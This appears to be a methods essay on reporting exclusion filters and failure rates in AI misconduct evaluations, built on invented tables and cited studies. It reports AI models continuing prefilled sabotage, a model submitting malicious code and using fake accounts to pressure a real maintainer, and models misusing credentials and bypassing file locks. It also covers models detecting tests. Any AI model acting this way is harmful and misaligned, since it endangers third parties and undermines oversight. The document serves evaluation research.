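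Evaluations often have several exclusion rules, and each needs its own count. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) has a table that does this well. It starts with 345,667 recorded agent runs, lists how many each of nine rules removed, and ends with 213,796 eligible runs, accounting for every run. Each excluded run counts only under the first rule it fails, so the numbers depend on the order of the rules. If evaluators apply the likelihood filter last, its count will include only contexts that passed every other check.

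### A completed report

The table below shows such a report for the earlier 1,000-context example. The last row adds a sorting of the removed contexts, and all the data are invented.

| Line of the report | Entry | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate after filtering | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | The model seldom fails |
| Score | Perplexity per token under the tested model, in its own template, counting only the agent's text | Another researcher with access to the model can check the scores |
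| Threshold | 3.5, the 99th percentile of the model's ordinary work, fixed before the test | The evaluator didn't tune it to the result, but it may remove rare situations |
| Contexts removed | 100 of 1,000 | The rate for the full set could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9% |
| Removed, by scenario and severity | Half-finished sabotage (severe): 100 of 120. Everything else: 0 of 880 | The 1.0% is weak evidence about sabotage |
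| Failure rate without the filter | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) | The filter removed 30 of the 39 failures |
| Failure rate in half-finished sabotage, without the filter | 32 of 120 (27%) | The model often continues sabotage that is already under way |
| Removed contexts, sorted by reading them | Broken text: 20, with 1 failure. Foreign style: 30, with 4. Plausible rare situations: 50, with 25 | Bad text explains few of the missing failures |

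A reader who stopped at the first line would think the model was safe. The fifth line shows that the test barely covers sabotage, even if the evaluator never runs the discarded contexts.

A second table can combine the likelihood bands with the results at several thresholds. The last column gives the failure rate for all contexts up to the top of each band, which is the rate the evaluator would report if the threshold were set there. The bands are also invented.

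| Perplexity | Contexts | Failures | Failure rate in the band | Failure rate up to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 to 3.5 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 3.5 to 5 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Above 5 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 3.9% |

Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 5 restores only 60 contexts but more than doubles the reported failure rate. All the contexts above 3.5 concern sabotage and most of those below it don't, so the difference in failure rates may not be due to improbability alone. The model fails in 30% of the removed contexts, compared with 1% of all kept contexts and 10% of the kept sabotage contexts. Evaluators should therefore also report the results for each band separately by scenario, where there are enough contexts.

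### Examining the discarded contexts

The evaluator should run the discarded contexts, or a random sample if there are too many, and have people read some of them. The readers shouldn't know which contexts led to failures, because knowing would tempt them to call those contexts broken.

Broken text has a fault that no real run would produce, such as a stray tag or a command for a tool the agent doesn't have. The evaluator can repair or drop it. Text in a foreign style describes plausible events but doesn't read like the tested model's writing. The evaluator can rewrite it in that model's style, check that the severity is unchanged, and run it again. If the text is sound and only the situation is unusual, the context belongs in the test.

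How the failures divide among these groups can reverse the conclusion. In the completed report, dropping only the 20 broken contexts leaves 38 failures in 980, which is still 3.9%. If 60 of the removed contexts had been broken and had included 27 of the failures, dropping them would have left 12 failures in 940, or 1.3%, and the filtered rate of 1.0% would have been nearly right.

A small sample can miss a group entirely. Suppose someone reads a random sample of 30 of the 100 discarded contexts and finds no plausible rare situations. The other 70 could still include eight, because a sample that size would miss all eight about 5% of the time.

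The groups also overlap. Souly and colleagues distinguish signs of a test that come from the task, such as unusually high stakes, from those that come from the environment, such as an implausible tool response. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool in which one model tests another in simulated scenarios, uses this distinction. A classifier checks the testing model's messages and requests a rewrite if they seem unrealistic. The classifier is supposed to remove signs from the environment and keep those the scenario needs, but Anthropic found the boundary unclear and reports that it sometimes intervenes too often or too rarely.

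Anthropic also published results with and without this classifier, and with and without manual edits to the scenarios. Together, the classifier and edits reduced signs that Claude models suspected a test by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that this was likely because the more realistic versions had made opportunities for such actions less conspicuous, and some models missed them. Without reading the transcripts, the researchers could easily have mistaken the lower scores for better behaviour.

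### When there are no failures

Suppose the model never fails in $n$ tests. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 900 contexts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.33%, or one in 300. An evaluator who wants to rule out rates above one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 contexts without a failure.

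The limit applies only to contexts like those in the test. If the kept set has 20 contexts about half-finished sabotage and the model fails in none of them, its failure rate in that situation could still be about 14%. (The shortcut gives 15% because it is slightly too high for small samples.) If the filter removes every sabotage context, $n$ is zero and the test sets no limit.

Tests that share material aren't independent. For example, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports 900 tests on Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each test cut a real coding session partway through and had a model play the user and the tools from there. The tested model never asserted outright that it was under evaluation, so the formula gives a limit of 0.33% on the rate of such assertions. But all 900 tests started from the same 100 sessions,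 each used nine times. If the outcome depended entirely on the session, there would be only 100 independent cases and the limit would be 3%.

The real limit is probably somewhere in between. Lim and Neo also had a judge compare 90 of the tests with real sessions, and differences between starting sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in how realistic the tests seemed. That is a different measure, but it suggests that tests from the same starting session can have a lot in common. The zero result also depends on what counts as a claim, because the scan marked five further tests as unsure.

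### Separating rarity from artificiality

A likelihood score can't show whether a context is rare or merely artificial, so the report needs other evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting prefill detection and prefill resistance separately. In a misconduct test, the evaluator can compare the failure rate in contexts the model labels as its own with the rate in contexts it labels as not its own. It is better to ask the model about authorship in a separate copy of the context, before its continuation can influence the answer. The evaluator should also ask about text the model wrote, to measure how often it mislabels that text.

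Discarding every context that the model calls fake would introduce another selection bias. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model called its targets "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. A rule that discards runs in which the model describes its targets as simulated would have excluded this real attack.

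Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, though they acknowledge that it is harder to interpret when the model is right about the simulation. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret if the model suspects a test. In their experiments, newer Anthropic models attacked less often but suspected an alignment test more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the decline in attacks came from better alignment.

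Evaluators can measure the effect of artificial wording more directly with matched pairs, which present the same facts in two styles, one imitating the tested model and one foreign to it. In an invented example with 50 situations, a model fails both versions of 10, only the own-style version of 9, only the foreign version of 1, and neither version of 30. Its failure rate is 38% in its own style and 22% in the foreign one, so the foreign style makes it look safer than it is. If style made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one among the ten situations with different outcomes would happen only about 2% of the time.

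Järviniemi and colleagues used a related design to test the effect of facts instead of style. When an agent's history on a long task no longer fits in the model's input, the agent often continues from a summary of its earlier work. They stopped the transcript of the July incident just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, produced the usual summary, and edited it to include evidence that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. A simulator then supplied all the tool responses. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The versions differ only in the edits, so comparing them gives much better evidence of what affects the model than comparing unrelated contexts with high and low scores.

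Comparing models requires a common set of contexts. Lim and Neo used the same 100 sessions for every model, and each model was worst in a different scenario. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed a file lock, and Kimi K3 most often treated a question as an instruction to change something. If a likelihood filter had chosen different sessions for each model, the filter could have caused part of this pattern. An evaluator who filters separately for each model should therefore report how many contexts the filter removed for each one and every model's failure rate on the full set.

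### What published evaluations disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit of about 3,200 simulated investigations. These include 163 scenarios prefilled with real sessions, which a screening pipeline chose as particularly good opportunities to subvert Anthropic and its safety work. The card thus shows that the selection favoured dangerous situations, but it doesn't give the number of sessions screened. The audit also scores harmful behaviour after the investigating model has inserted harmful turns in Opus 5's voice. The judge gives this score only when the investigating model used a prefill, and the card doesn't report how often that happened, so readers can't tell how many cases the average covers.

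The card also reproduces results from AISI, which tested whether models would continue a prefilled trajectory in which they compromise safety research. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. If the samples were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit for Opus 5 would be about 0.4%. AISI reports that Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.8% of cases, and cautions that models may notice a test without mentioning it.

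AISI's summary doesn't describe how it selected or excluded the trajectories. This isn't evidence that AISI used a likelihood filter, or any filter, because the summary is short and AISI publishes longer accounts of its methods elsewhere.

Research papers often disclose more about how items were selected. Wang and colleagues recorded why they dropped each preference question and which retained question it duplicated. They also filtered the inserted text for clarity rather than likelihood, dropping an item if Claude Haiku 4.5, given only that text, predicted wrongly which option the continuation would favour.

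Lim and Neo narrowed a public dataset to 716 sessions with English prompts and code written entirely by an agent, excluding sessions labelled as misaligned. They drew 100 of these, balanced across projects, because a random draw would have taken about 30 from a single codebase. The exclusion suits their question of whether agents go too far in ordinary work, but it means the results don't cover sessions where the agent has already misbehaved.

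Length limits are another common rule. For one comparison, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with roughly 3,000 donated transcripts. It removed those from sub-agents and those with five or fewer turns or more than 70,000 tokens, then sampled 20 of the rest at random. It explains the upper limit (the judging model couldn't handle longer transcripts) but doesn't report how many transcripts each rule removed. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which adds shutdown requests to recorded sessions, excludes sessions above its length limit instead of shortening them. If some situations arise only late in long sessions, such limits can remove them as thoroughly as a likelihood filter would.

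Järviniemi and colleagues disclosed that they left GPT-6 Astra out of their experiments with edited summaries because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results, and they repeated this under the affected graphs. In a second evaluation, with 100 simulated scenarios, they kept Astra and added a warning. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 32% of runs, second only to Mythos 5 at 60%, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Evaluators could treat doubtful forced contexts the same way, so that readers see both the failure rate and the reason to doubt it.

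None of the selection rules described here uses the tested model's likelihood.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Running the 100 discarded contexts adds 11% to a test of 900. That can take a lot of computing time if each run is long, and Järviniemi and colleagues allowed up to 50 turns in theirs. A random sample of 20 takes less and still gives a rough failure rate. At ten minutes each, one person can read 30 contexts in five hours. This is a small amount of work for a result that may influence whether a company releases a model.

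The main text can give the failure rates before and after filtering together (e.g. "1.0% after filtering, 3.9% before") and name any scenario that lost most of its contexts. The rest can go in an appendix, since few readers want six extra tables.

An evaluator may reasonably worry that the unfiltered rate includes reactions to stray tags and clumsy writing, and that people will quote it as if it were correct. The unfiltered rate shouldn't replace the filtered one as the only headline figure, but hiding it doesn't make the filtered rate accurate. The evaluator can add a third rate that excludes only the contexts that readers judged to be broken, and explain which of the three rates measures what the test was meant to measure.

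If a deployed service uses the same filter, attackers can adapt their text to a published threshold, so a developer may reasonably keep the threshold private. Publishing it carries little risk if the filter is used only in an evaluation, because the filter then protects no one from attack. The contexts are more sensitive than the threshold because they may contain working attacks. If the contexts end up in training data, the test also becomes less useful for later models.

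Evaluators can publish the counts of discarded contexts and show the texts only to trusted reviewers. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at both organisations read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI is also sharing them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. A similar arrangement would let outsiders check whether the discarded contexts were really broken.
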